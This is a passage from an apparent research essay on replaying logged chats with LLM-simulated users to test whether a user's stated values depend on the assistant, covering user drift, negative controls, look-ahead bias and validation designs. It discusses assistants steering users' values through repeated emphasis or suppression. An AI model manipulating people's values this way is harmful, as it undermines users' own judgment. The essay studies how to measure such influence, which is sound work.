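About three quarters of the simulated shoppers with the label became frustrated, whichever assistant they had. Among those with the rules, frustration depended on the assistant, and the average rules gave rates fairly close to the real ones. The low-patience rules are useful for testing an assistant on difficult customers, but not for estimating how often ordinary people get frustrated.

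For the woman, the starting state might be "undecided about the job", and the rules would determine how much she changes her mind when an assistant dwells on one side. Nobody knows the right rules for her. Taking them from her log brings back look-ahead bias, and rules for an average user may not fit her. As with a conditional script, whoever sets the rules largely determines the result.

Simulated users with turn-by-turn states aren't fully natural either. In WildChat, 11.5% of real conversations included highly detailed requests, compared with 24.5% for the standard simulator and 21.1% for the one with turn-by-turn states. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, compared with 28.7% for the standard simulator and 30.2% for the one with turn-by-turn states. The paper says its method resolves these distortions, but the improvement on these two measures is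 small. The method did much better on the number of turns and message length.

The third remedy is to give the simulator information about the assistant it will talk to, by including the assistant's instructions or a short description of its behaviour in the training data. Real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per message to the terse assistant, which was not in that data. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, and one given information about the assistant wrote 13.2. Adding turn-by-turn states reduced this to 11.8. But the training requires recorded conversations between real people and many different assistants. If those people chose their assistants, the simulator will also learn what kind of person chooses each one, which can cause user drift.

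### How the assistant changes who the user is

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains user drift with an example of two health coaches and a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical detail, and the other speaks in general terms. The prompt doesn't say how fit the man is, so the simulator infers it from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone who rarely exercises with the other. If the man who rarely exercises is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

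Athletes do have more technical conversations about exercise, and language models learn from text that reflects this, so guessing that the man is an athlete is a reasonable inference. But in an experiment it is a mistake, because a real man's fitness at the start wouldn't depend on which coach the researchers assigned him.

Let L be what the prompt specifies about a user, X everything that is true of the user, A the assistant and Y the outcome, here whether she makes the value statement. The average outcome for real users randomly assigned to assistant a is:

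E[ Y(a) | L ] = ∫ E[ Y | A = a, X, L ] P( X | L ) dX

For simulated users it is:

E[ Y | A = a, L ] = ∫ E[ Y | A = a, X, L ] P( X | A = a, L ) dX

Each integral weights the average response of each kind of user to the assistant by how common that kind is. The mix of users in the first integral, P(X | L), is the same for every assistant, while the mix in the second depends on the assistant.

For the job offer, suppose that only two kinds of women might have written the opening, those who are close to their fathers and those who are not. The figures below are invented, but they produce the recurrence rates from the running example.

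| | Original assistant | Neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Women close to their fathers who make the statement | 70% | 45% |
| Other women who make it | 20% | 10% |
| Simulated women who are close to their fathers | 80% | 40% |
| Recurrence rate in the simulation | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Recurrence rate if 60% are close in both conditions | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The simulation gives a dependence of 0.36. It would be 0.19 if both conditions had the same mix of women, so nearly half of the measured figure comes from the simulator playing a different mix in each. The original assistant raises the rate by 0.25 among women who are close to their fathers and by 0.10 among the others, and both effects are smaller than the simulated 0.36.

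Drift can also hide dependence. If the neutral assistant spends a paragraph on pensions, the simulator may start to play someone near retirement with a very elderly father. She might put family first for that reason, which would raise the neutral assistant's recurrence rate.

Drift is different from a change of mind. The original assistant may persuade the woman that she should stay near her father, and the test is supposed to detect that. But the assistant can't change how often she visited him last year. If the simulated woman visited weekly in one condition and twice a year in the other, the researchers have compared two different women.

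### Prices that changed the past

Gui and Toubia (2025) had already found this problem in simulated shopping in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, which first appeared in 2023. They asked GPT-4o mini to play customers considering 40 grocery products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal one. Before asking whether the customers would buy, they had the model fill in details that the prompt left out. When the price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for a competing product, a later expiry date and a higher price for the customer's last purchase, even though a price set today can't change what someone paid in the past.

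The resulting demand curve was implausible. Simulated demand rose with price at first and then fell, even when the researchers ignored the answers for free products. Among about 1,000 people recruited to match the US population, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could describe a price that an experimenter set or one that the customer happened to find. In the second case, the price gives information about the shop and its other products, which affects the model's response. A replay has the same ambiguity. Researchers want to know what the woman would write if they gave her this assistant, but the simulator may instead predict what people having this sort of conversation usually write.

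### Testing for drift with traits that no assistant could change

Researchers can't directly observe which person a simulator is simulating, but they can question the simulated user. Lin and colleagues use a negative control, an idea from epidemiology that means an outcome the treatment can't affect. After simulated users have interacted with each assistant, the researchers ask them about traits such as race and citizenship. The assistant can't change these traits, so if the answers differ between assistants, the simulator has changed the person it is simulating.

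To measure the difference, they use the total variation distance between the two sets of answers, where Z is the answer and the sum runs over all possible answers:

TVD = ½ Σ | P( Z | A = 1, L ) − P( Z | A = 0, L ) |

Suppose the simulated woman says how often she saw her father last year. With the original assistant, she says weekly in 70% of replays, monthly in 20% and less often in 10%. With the neutral assistant, the figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points, and half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30. This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. Zero means they already match, and 1 means they have no answers in common.

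Chance alone keeps the distance above zero. If answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly with both assistants, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 replays of each and about 0.25 with five, even without any drift. Researchers can find the right baseline by running two sets of replays with the same assistant and measuring the distance between them.

The choice of question is just as important, because a useful control must be related to whatever might drift. Questions about race and citizenship would probably reveal little about whether the simulator has changed how close the woman is to her father. Questions about her past visits, how many siblings she has and whether she grew up nearby would be better. Questions about her values would be poor controls, because an assistant can change real people's answers to them too.

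Some controls in the study have this weakness. Besides race and citizenship, Lin and colleagues used political ideology, party and answers to other policy questions. They asked about these after the user had read a leading statement on immigration. Someone who has just read that border security should be a top concern might well call dealing with terrorism a higher priority. Part of the measured distance could therefore be a realistic response to the statement.

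### How much the simulators drifted

Lin and colleagues looked for drift in a survey and in conversations about books and films. In the survey, simulated users read a statement that presented illegal immigration as either a high or a low priority, then said which they thought it was. In the conversations, users asked for a recommendation and talked for several turns with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about a particular title. They then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The prompts gave only the user's age and sex, taken from people in existing datasets.

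For most models, each setting had 100 such users and 30 trials per user with each version of the statement or assistant. The researchers asked the main question, the negative controls and questions about further details in separate copies of the conversation, so that no answer could affect another. For Gemini 3 Flash, they could afford only 10 users with five trials each, too few to compare its distances directly with those of the other models.

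In many cases, negative controls differed substantially between conditions before any correction. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, though the small Gemma-3-4B drifted much more. In the conversations, drift varied widely. Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B drifted very little when discussing films, and were also the worst at recalling the user's stated details after a conversation about books. The researchers suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context.

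That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, replacing an old simulator with a better one could make a values test less reliable. But the evidence is mixed. Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the survey, which doesn't fit the explanation. GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer the control questions in some settings, and if it refuses with both assistants, the distance will be small even if it is simulating two quite different users.

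To reduce drift, the researchers added details to the prompt two at a time, so the simulator had less to infer. They started with region and income, then education and marital status, then religion and how often the user attended services. They then added answers to 20 questions chosen for the subject, such as whether the user worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. The details came from the simulated users. After each round, the researchers pooled a user's answers from both conditions, picked one set at random and gave it to that user in both conditions of the next round.

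In the survey, the distance eventually fell for the models, though for some, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3, it first rose when the researchers added general facts such as income and education. Details about religion and the survey's subject were better at reducing it. In the conversations, the distance fell clearly for many combinations of model and subject but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The measured effect of the statement or assistant also changed in the early rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues point out that a settled estimate can still be biased, because further details of the same kind may have stopped making a difference.

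### When the remedies conflict

More detail about the woman, especially about her family, should reduce drift. The rest of her log could supply it, but that log also includes her statement that family matters more than money, and adding that statement would bring back look-ahead bias. The most relevant details are therefore often the most likely to cause this bias.

Lin and colleagues let the simulator invent the details instead of taking them from the log, but the problem remains. Their list for the book and film conversations includes questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition and social status. These are reasonable background details for someone choosing a film, but in a values test they are close to the outcome being measured.

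Suppose researchers used this method on the job offer and asked the simulated woman whether family comes before money. She might say yes in 60% of conversations with the original assistant and 24% with the neutral one, for an average of 42%. If the researchers then give 42% of the simulated women this value in both conditions, and the women act on it, the statement will recur in about 42 of 100 replays with each assistant, so measured dependence will be about zero. The method will have removed the drift, but also any real persuasion, because it treats a view that the assistant may have changed as a fact about the user.

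Facts from the log can also lead to a false causal answer. In her second message, the woman might have written that she sees her father about once a week. This was true before the chat, but the assistant chose what to ask her about. A profile built from her replies would contain several facts about her father and none about her pension, so a simulator that read it would probably talk about her father with any assistant.

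When Gui and Toubia told simulated customers that a competing product cost $8.26, the customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't check the competing product's price, but the simulated ones could hardly ignore it once it was in the prompt.

Adding many details to a simulated user's description can make its answers less accurate, even if each detail is harmless on its own. Gui and Toubia gave simulated customers increasingly full descriptions of real people and compared the results with those people's choices. With 14 demographic facts, the average error in the probability of buying was 0.225. Adding one very relevant detail, how readily each person spent money, reduced the error to 0.097. The error then mostly rose as the researchers added traits such as risk aversion and attitudes to the environment, reaching 0.203 with 25 details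 and 0.193 with 30.

Another approach is to explain the experiment's design to the model without adding any information about the user. Gui and Toubia told the model that the price had been chosen at random from a stated range and that the customer didn't know this. Every model they tested became more accurate, by between 1% and over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. In a replay, the prompt could explain that researchers assigned the assistant at random and that the woman's history is the same whichever assistant she gets.

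This avoids look-ahead bias, but its benefit for conversations is unknown because the experiments used single purchase decisions. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Details that are safe to add

For the job offer, a detail must describe something that was fixed before the conversation, and the original assistant must not have influenced whether that detail ended up in the profile. The table applies these two tests to some possible details.

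| Detail | Source | Safe to add? |
|---|---|---|
| Her father lives nearby | Her opening message | Yes, and every replay already includes it |
| Her age and occupation | A form she completed before the chat | Yes, but may do little to reduce drift |
| She sees him on Sundays | Her answer to the original assistant | Only in a separate comparison |
| She lets the assistant lead | A model's reading of the whole log | No |
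| She puts family before money | Her fourth message | No |
| Number of siblings, years in the city | Invented from her opening alone | Yes, if it varies between replays |
| How much she values family | Simulated answers after meeting the assistants | No |

The invented facts are the most useful for reducing drift. Before any assistant replies, researchers could have a language model read the woman's opening and write 100 short life histories that fit it. In one she has two brothers in the same city, and in another she is an only child who moved there last year. Researchers would use each history once with every assistant, so the mix of women would start out the same in each condition. The histories would contain no information from later in the log. They should also leave out her views on family and money, since the replays are meant to test whether those change.

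Gui and Toubia did something similar. They had GPT-4o mini invent 500 customers for each product before it saw the experimental price, then used the same customers at every price. This brought the demand curve closer to the human one but didn't fully correct it, so invented histories probably won't remove all drift either.

A questionnaire about her values, completed before the conversation, would pass both tests because nothing the original assistant said in that chat could have influenced her answers. But if her answers include "family comes first", a simulator prompted with them may repeat it to every assistant, even if the real woman wouldn't have brought it up. It would be better to keep the questionnaire out of the prompt and compare her answers with the replay results afterwards, but ordinary logs don't include one.

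To decide when the histories have enough detail, researchers should leave some negative controls out of them. If a history includes the fact that the woman has two brothers, the simulator will give her two brothers with any assistant, even if it still changes everything else about her. Researchers can then add a few facts at a time until the distance on the remaining controls is about the same as between two runs with one assistant. They should do this before looking at the value statements. If the distance stays well above that baseline, they are still comparing different women, and the difference between the recurrence rates doesn't measure the assistant's influence.

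## How closely simulated users match real people under influence

A simulated woman can have the same brothers, job and visiting habits in every replay and still react to the assistant differently from the real woman. Replay needs a simulated woman who changes her mind exactly when the real one would have.

As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 women who might have written her opening, 25 would tell any assistant that family matters more than money, and another 20 would say so only after several replies about their fathers. The true recurrence rates are then 0.45 with the original assistant and 0.25 with the neutral one, so dependence is 0.20. If those replies sway the simulator in 50 cases instead of 20, measured dependence rises to 0.50. If they never sway it, measured dependence is zero and the statement looks entirely persistent.

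A simulated user who is too easily persuaded can also hide a statement's dependence on the assistant. If another company's assistant mentions family only once, and that persuades the simulated woman when the real one would have needed three mentions, the statement will recur about equally often with both assistants.

### Simulated copies of 391 people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK how far they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. After each rating, participants read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Participants then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found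 them. Each of six language models simulated every participant. The prompt gave the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, followed by the same comments.

Five of the six models showed no significant tendency to agree or disagree more than the people did. GPT-5-Mini's average rating was the closest, about 0.01 points from the human average on a five-point scale, but its predictions of each person's final rating were off by 0.82 points on average. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had the smallest average error for individuals, at 0.64 points. These errors are hard to judge without knowing how large they would be for a model that assumed nobody ever changes their mind.

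The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less. If a slight shift is enough to make the simulated woman write that family matters more, the frequent shifts will make a replay exaggerate how much her answer depends on the assistant. But if it takes a large shift, the models' small shifts will hide that dependence. The models also mostly gave too many neutral ratings and too few extreme ones. Putting family before money is a definite position, so a simulator with this bias would probably express it too rarely with every assistant, which would tend to shrink the differences between assistants.

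Even when a simulated person shifted by the right amount, the reason may have been wrong. The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of the people they simulated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. Simulated people mostly agreed about which comment was most convincing, though real people often disagreed. Some models also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw each statement negated. After reading the comments on basic income, people lowered their support by 0.43 points if they had seen the original statement and 0.36 if they had seen the negated one. For Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the figures were 0.54 and 0.05. A simulated woman might answer differently depending on whether the assistant asks about "staying near" her father or "moving away" from him, even if the real woman would not have.

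The result about the first rating matters most for replay. Pohl and colleagues also had the models guess that rating from the rest of the person's profile and then update their guess, and all six failed at both steps. When the researchers instead kept the real first rating and removed the demographic and personality details, the three models they tested did about as well as before.

The woman's opening message mentions a salary and a father but not how she weighs them, so a simulator has to estimate her starting position, which these models did badly. Its estimate may be a little better than theirs, because an opening message probably reveals more about her priorities than her age and personality scores would. Taking the answer from her later messages would bring back look-ahead bias. A questionnaire before the chat would supply it, but the simulator might then repeat her answers to every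 assistant, as discussed earlier. Leaving her answers out evidently causes errors too, and only a comparison with real people could show which error is larger.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

People who post on r/changemyview mark any reply that changed their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to build 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models played the poster, read each reply separately, and judged whether it had changed "their" view.

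Half of the replies had worked, so random guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, the worst, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the best. They did poorly partly because one post doesn't reveal much about its writer, and a human stranger reading the same texts might not do much better.

How often the models gave way is more informative. The percentages below are calculated from the error rates that Chen and colleagues report.

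| Model and role | Gave way to replies that had worked | Gave way to replies that hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 84% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, playing the poster | 57% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 38% | 27% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% |

Results depend heavily on the choice of model or role and only slightly on the choice of reply. If researchers used the first of these simulators to compare two assistants that both argue for something, it would give way to both, and the comparison would show little dependence on the assistant. The comparison would show much more dependence if the second assistant argued for nothing.

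In the last row, each model acted as an observer and had to predict whether the reply would change someone else's mind. All eight models became more resistant in this role. Gui and Toubia's remedy for user drift also made the model an observer, so a similar prompt in a replay might make the simulated woman harder to influence. Dependence would then fall for a reason unrelated to drift.

Models and people also responded differently to some features of the text. Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both more often, but replies that used new vocabulary worked better on people and worse on models. Models were persuaded more often when the original post contained many words like "I" and "my", which made no difference to real posters. An opening about one's own father is full of such words, so the simulated woman may be more persuadable than the real one. In a comparison based on only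 about 60 replies, purely emotional appeals worked on people 42% of the time and on models 24% of the time. If the original assistant was appealing to her feelings, this difference would bias a replay towards making her less persuadable.

About 45% of the posts defended a value judgment, and the models matched people about as poorly on those as on posts about facts and policies. Simulators were bad in general at predicting who would be persuaded, with no sign that they were especially bad with values. No published study seems to have tested whether a simulated user makes the same value statements as a particular person talking to an assistant. The closest evidence seems to be this breakdown and the guessed first ratings.

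Averaging several simulators wouldn't solve the problem, because the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

Both studies differ quite a bit from a chat about a job. People read comments from strangers once and couldn't reply, and the forum's users had asked for their views to be challenged. The models in the forum study also had no information about the posters beyond the post. But a chat adds several more rounds in which a simulator can react wrongly, so there is little reason to expect it to do better there.

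### Simulators with the habits of an assistant

Most simulators are models trained to be helpful assistants and then prompted to act as users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* looked for the effects of that training inside Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. The researchers had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They subtracted its average internal activations as an assistant from those as a user, which gave them a direction associated with being a user. When they shifted the model's activations along this direction, it wrote shorter, more casual messages.

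As conversations got longer, the simulator's activations along this direction weakened. The direction also pointed weakly away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative". If the simulator slides back towards its assistant habits, it will presumably become more agreeable as the conversation goes on, which would exaggerate dependence. The effect may be small in the woman's case, because her value statement comes in her fourth message and the conversations in this test had 20 to 40 messages.

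Pushing the model harder towards the user role made it less realistic in some ways. When it played students in maths tutoring, 39% of its messages expressed doubt without any push and 57% did with the strongest push, compared with 34% for real students. The push also blurred the differences between user profiles. In a replay, this would make the woman and the other users behave more alike, so a value she brought to the conversation would look like something anyone would say about a job offer. These results come mainly from one small model, and other language models did the scoring.

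*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the same airline and retail customers on 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The table shows how GPT-4o differed from the human customers. The last column is an inference about how each difference would affect a values test.

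| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o | Likely effect in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Goes along with the assistant's framing, so dependence looks larger |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Follows the assistant's lead, so dependence looks larger |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | More text in which to state a value, so recurrence rates rise with every assistant |
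| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Fewer firm statements, so recurrence rates fall with every assistant |

Simulators also tended to give more information upfront than real people, which can look like persistence in a replay. So the same simulator can exaggerate dependence through its politeness and persistence through the extra information, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

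These measures are rough, because they count words and patterns and the human customers were playing a role, but they suggest that better prompting or a newer model won't easily fix the problem. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better. A prompt based on the researchers' findings made some of GPT-5-Mini's behaviours more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

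How firmly a simulated user holds its position also depends on the goals in its prompt. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, the simulators had detailed instructions about what to book and in what order. When a booking failed, suggesting alternatives that weren't in those instructions had little effect. The simulator completed 90.0% of workflows correctly when the assistant made these suggestions and 92.8% when it only restated each attempt. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which had only a Reddit post to go on, was persuaded by three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade real people. Bookings and opinions aren't directly comparable, but a simulated woman whose prompt gives her a firm goal will probably resist most assistants, while one whose prompt leaves her priorities open may be persuaded by most of them.

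### Models trained to write as users

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, started with base models, which have learned from ordinary text but have had no assistant training. They trained these models on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict each user message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. The larger model, UserLM-8b, sounds much more like a person than a prompted assistant does. A detector of AI-written text gave its opening messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user.

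One test measured how often simulated users stick to their question when the assistant tries to change the subject. For example, a user asks who sang a particular song, and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests talking about unusual instruments instead. Over 2,000 such exchanges, UserLM-8b stuck to its question 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 71.0% of the time. Naous and colleagues count sticking to the question as success, which makes sense for simulating someone with a task to complete. But they give no human figure for this test, and real people do sometimes accept a change of subject. If people would stick to their question 85% of the time, UserLM-8b would do so too often, and a values test that used it would overestimate how much users persist. Ignoring a change of subject is also quite different from resisting a suggestion about what matters in life.

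A replay would need some changes to this method. GPT-4o wrote each summary of the user's aims after reading the whole conversation, which would introduce look-ahead bias into a replay. UserLM-8b also often added demands that weren't in its summary, which GPT-4o rarely did. Real users add demands too, but a simulator that invents demands may also invent values, which would raise the background rate. UserLM-8b also imitates users in general, so it can represent this woman only through what her opening reveals.

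UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index in the customer-service comparison, below most of the general-purpose models. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow complex role-play instructions. UserLM-8b may well do better in a chat about a job offer, which needs fewer instructions and is closer to the conversations in WildChat, but the published tests don't cover that kind of conversation.

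### Better results for groups than for individuals

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the more encouraging evidence. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on maths problems or wrote documents with one of nine assistants. Participants then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the users in new conversations, and a language model rated the assistants in those. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups for each task, such as one assistant's conversations about writing emails. With the best user profiles, the correlation between human and simulated averages was 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents. For single conversations with the same simulators, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.33.

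Averaging helps because it removes much of the variation specific to each person and run. This suits replay, which also estimates rates over many runs. But the profiles came from the real conversations, including how each user had responded to the assistant's suggestions, so look-ahead bias may have inflated the correlations. Without profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55.

The simulators also ranked assistants less accurately when people liked them about equally. The rank correlation between simulated and real users' average ratings of the nine assistants was 0.88 for maths but only 0.37 for documents. On documents, people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was little difference to rank them by. A replay that compares two similar commercial assistants would have the same problem.

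Rating an assistant is also easier to simulate than changing one's mind. A tutor who gets the algebra wrong is bad for nearly every student, but three questions about their father will affect some people a lot and others not at all. Dou and colleagues show that simulated users can be useful in aggregate despite being poor copies of individuals, but not that they are influenced as often as real users.

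### A validation study

Researchers could test how closely simulated users match real people by giving each person one of the two assistants and checking whether replays predict what happens. They would recruit volunteers who are deciding whether to take a job in another city. After each person writes an opening message, a random draw would decide whether the original assistant or a non-directive one replies. Neither assistant could have influenced the opening message in that chat, and random assignment should give the two groups similar values on average. Before reading any conversations, the researchers would list the value statements they plan to count, to avoid picking ones that happened to be common in one group.

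The researchers would then replay every opening with both assistants, including the one the person never used. The simulator would see nothing the person wrote after the opening. The same classifier would label the real and simulated messages, and the researchers would check its errors on each kind separately, because values may be easier to detect in a simulator's tidy prose.

Suppose 400 people talk to each assistant, and the researchers try three simulators. The table shows made-up rates for the statement that family should matter more than pay.

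| | Original assistant | Non-directive assistant | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Simulator A | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Simulator B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Simulator C | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The margin of error on the human figure is about 0.06, so the true dependence is probably between 0.09 and 0.21. Simulator A's users are too easily influenced, and B's are hardly influenced at all. Simulator C gets the dependence right, although its users make the statement too often with both assistants. Researchers could use C to estimate dependence on this subject, but not to calculate the lower bound on the probability of necessity, because C's rates give 0.36 and the human rates give 0.43.

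A simulator could also get the average right by overestimating the influence on people who mention a parent and underestimating it on everyone else. To check, researchers could sort the openings into four equal groups by predicted dependence and calculate the human figure in each. With about 100 people per assistant in a group, the margin grows to about 0.12, which is still small enough to catch large errors. If the people predicted to be most influenced turn out no more influenced than the rest, the simulator can't predict from an opening who is persuadable.

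Researchers who adjust simulator A until it matches these 800 people will need to test it on new people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. The test results would also apply only to similar conditions. A simulator that works for conversations about job offers might fail for conversations about divorce, or with an assistant that argues more forcefully. And people who know that researchers will read their chats may write less about their fathers than they would in private.

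A document-writing conversation in *SimulatorArena* cost $6.50 with a real person and about $0.10 with a simulated one. At that rate, 800 human conversations would cost around $5,200, though people facing a real decision would be harder to recruit. *SimulatorArena* is the closest precedent for the design, because its participants chose their own topics and then received a random assistant. Its data could serve for a pilot, but with 51 document conversations per assistant, the margin of error on a comparison like the one above would be about 0.17, larger than the effect itself.

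An easier first check would be to repeat the experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* with simulated participants. Researchers could give them the same dilemmas and assistants, then see whether their questionnaire answers shift about as much as real people's did. This would test influence on values directly, but it would measure questionnaire scores, not what people write in the chat.

### What validation can't settle about one person

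In the example, 140 of the 400 people who talked to the original assistant made the statement. If the non-directive assistant had replied instead, about 80 of the 400 would probably have made it. So at least about 60 of the 140 made a statement they wouldn't have made to the non-directive assistant. The data don't show which people these were, because each person in the study talked to only one of the two assistants about the decision.

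Even a simulator that passes every check can't tell us whether a woman who made the statement to the original assistant would also have made it to the non-directive one. One simulator might give every woman who writes a particular opening a 35% chance of making the statement to the original assistant and, independently, a 20% chance of making it to the non-directive one. In another, 20% of these women might always make the statement, 15% make it only to the original assistant, and the rest never make it. Both simulators predict rates of 35% and 20%, so they match the human data equally well. But among women who made the statement to the original assistant, the share who wouldn't have made it to the non-directive one is 80% in the first simulator and 43% in the second. Recruiting more people won't show which is right, because the simulators differ only in how the two outcomes are paired, and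 nobody can observe both outcomes for the same woman.

Having the same person talk to both assistants doesn't solve this either. By the second conversation, she has thought about her father and perhaps written that he matters more than the money. If the researchers wait until she has forgotten, she will probably have decided about the job.

People also vary in ways that their openings don't reveal. In *SimulatorArena*, when two people wrote about the same document topic with the same assistant, they rated it differently in 78.5% of cases and by more than a point in 41.9%. Even an excellent simulator that saw only the topic and the assistant couldn't have predicted both people's ratings when they differed. After a successful validation study, a company could reasonably report that its assistant raises the rate of statements about family by about 15 percentage points among people considering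 a job elsewhere. But it couldn't tell any of the 140 people whether their own statement was one of the extra ones.

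## Whether a value that depends on the assistant is still the user's own

Suppose the simulator has passed every check, the rates are right, and this particular woman would not have told the neutral assistant that family matters more than money. To conclude that the value isn't hers, we would also have to show that she wouldn't have held it without the original assistant, and that a value someone holds only because of an assistant isn't their own. The converse argument is that if she would say the same thing to any assistant, then no assistant gave her the value, so she brought it to the conversation, and whatever she brought is hers.

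Both arguments break down in quite ordinary cases.

### When the statement depends on the assistant

A value is elicited when someone already holds it and the conversation leads them to state it. The woman may have turned down a job abroad two years ago for her father's sake, but seen no reason to mention it while discussing rent until the original assistant asked about him. In that case, her statement depended on the assistant's question, though she already held the value.

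A value is adopted when someone comes to hold it during the conversation, which can happen in better and worse ways. The assistant might point out to a user that a five-hour journey would matter if her father had a fall. She thinks this over and decides it outweighs the salary. She wouldn't have held the value without the assistant, but we don't usually say a conviction stops being yours because a friend gave you a good reason for it. She might instead go along with the assistant because it keeps returning to the subject, which is closer to what people worry about.

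A value is suppressed when someone holds it but the conversation keeps them from stating it. If the neutral assistant answers every message with a list of pay and pension figures, the woman may feel that mentioning her father would be out of place. The original assistant then seems to have caused a statement she would have made to almost anyone else.

All of these could produce the basic results from the running example: 60 recurrences in 100 replays with the original assistant, 24 with the neutral one, and 6 from other users' openings. Replays with more comparison assistants could help to distinguish them. The counts in the table are invented, and the middle column is for an assistant that mentions the risk of a fall once and then moves on to rent.

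| What happened in the logged conversation | Open questions | One reason, given once | Fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question elicited an old value | 48 | 40 | 20 |
| She accepted a reason | 26 | 56 | 22 |
| She went along with repeated emphasis | 26 | 27 | 22 |
| She would have said it, but the neutral assistant silences her | 57 | 58 | 55 |

Real results would be messier because several of these can be true of one person. They would also need evidence from outside the replays. The best evidence that a value was elicited would come from before the chat, such as a message to her brother about the job she turned down. To tell whether she was persuaded by a reason or only by emphasis, researchers could check whether she changes her mind when the reason no longer applies. If she accepted the argument about a fall, learning that her sister is moving in with their father should change her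 mind more than equally important news about rent. For a suppressed value, what she told a friend about the job that week would be useful evidence.

### When the statement persists

Every assistant may push users the same way, as in the earlier example, where a statement recurred in 35 of 100 replays with each of the three assistants. To check for this, researchers could ask volunteers to write about their decision before they open a chat, or randomly assign some of them to talk it over with a friend instead of with an assistant.

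Conversations from before the log begins may also have changed her. Rates of 60 with the original assistant, 58 with the neutral one and 6 from other users' openings would be about as strong a sign of ownership as replay can give, but they could still reflect the influence of an earlier chat. Such influence can last, since the moral ratings that Teng and colleagues' chatbot made stricter were still stricter two weeks later. Researchers with access to the earlier chats could start the replays from the first one that mentions the job. If those chats were with a different company's assistant, they would probably have to ask her about them.

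The third possibility is that almost anyone would make the statement. The rates might then be 60, 58 and 55. Because the background rate of 55 is so close to the other two, researchers can't attribute the statement to anything particular about her, but that doesn't show she is insincere. Most people who say they love their fathers do love them. The rates can't distinguish a woman who holds the value from one who only repeats it, so researchers would need to find out what she would give up for it.

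Asking her about the sacrifice might produce a different answer from asking what matters more. *The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes an experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. In 41% of cases they chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this, because choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. Asking her to choose between family and money also invites the noble answer, but asking how much more she would have to be paid might not.

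### Preferences that people construct when asked

If the two questions get conflicting answers, Slovic's view is that she may not have had a preference before she was asked. He argues that people often construct a preference while someone is asking about it, and that the method of asking affects the result.

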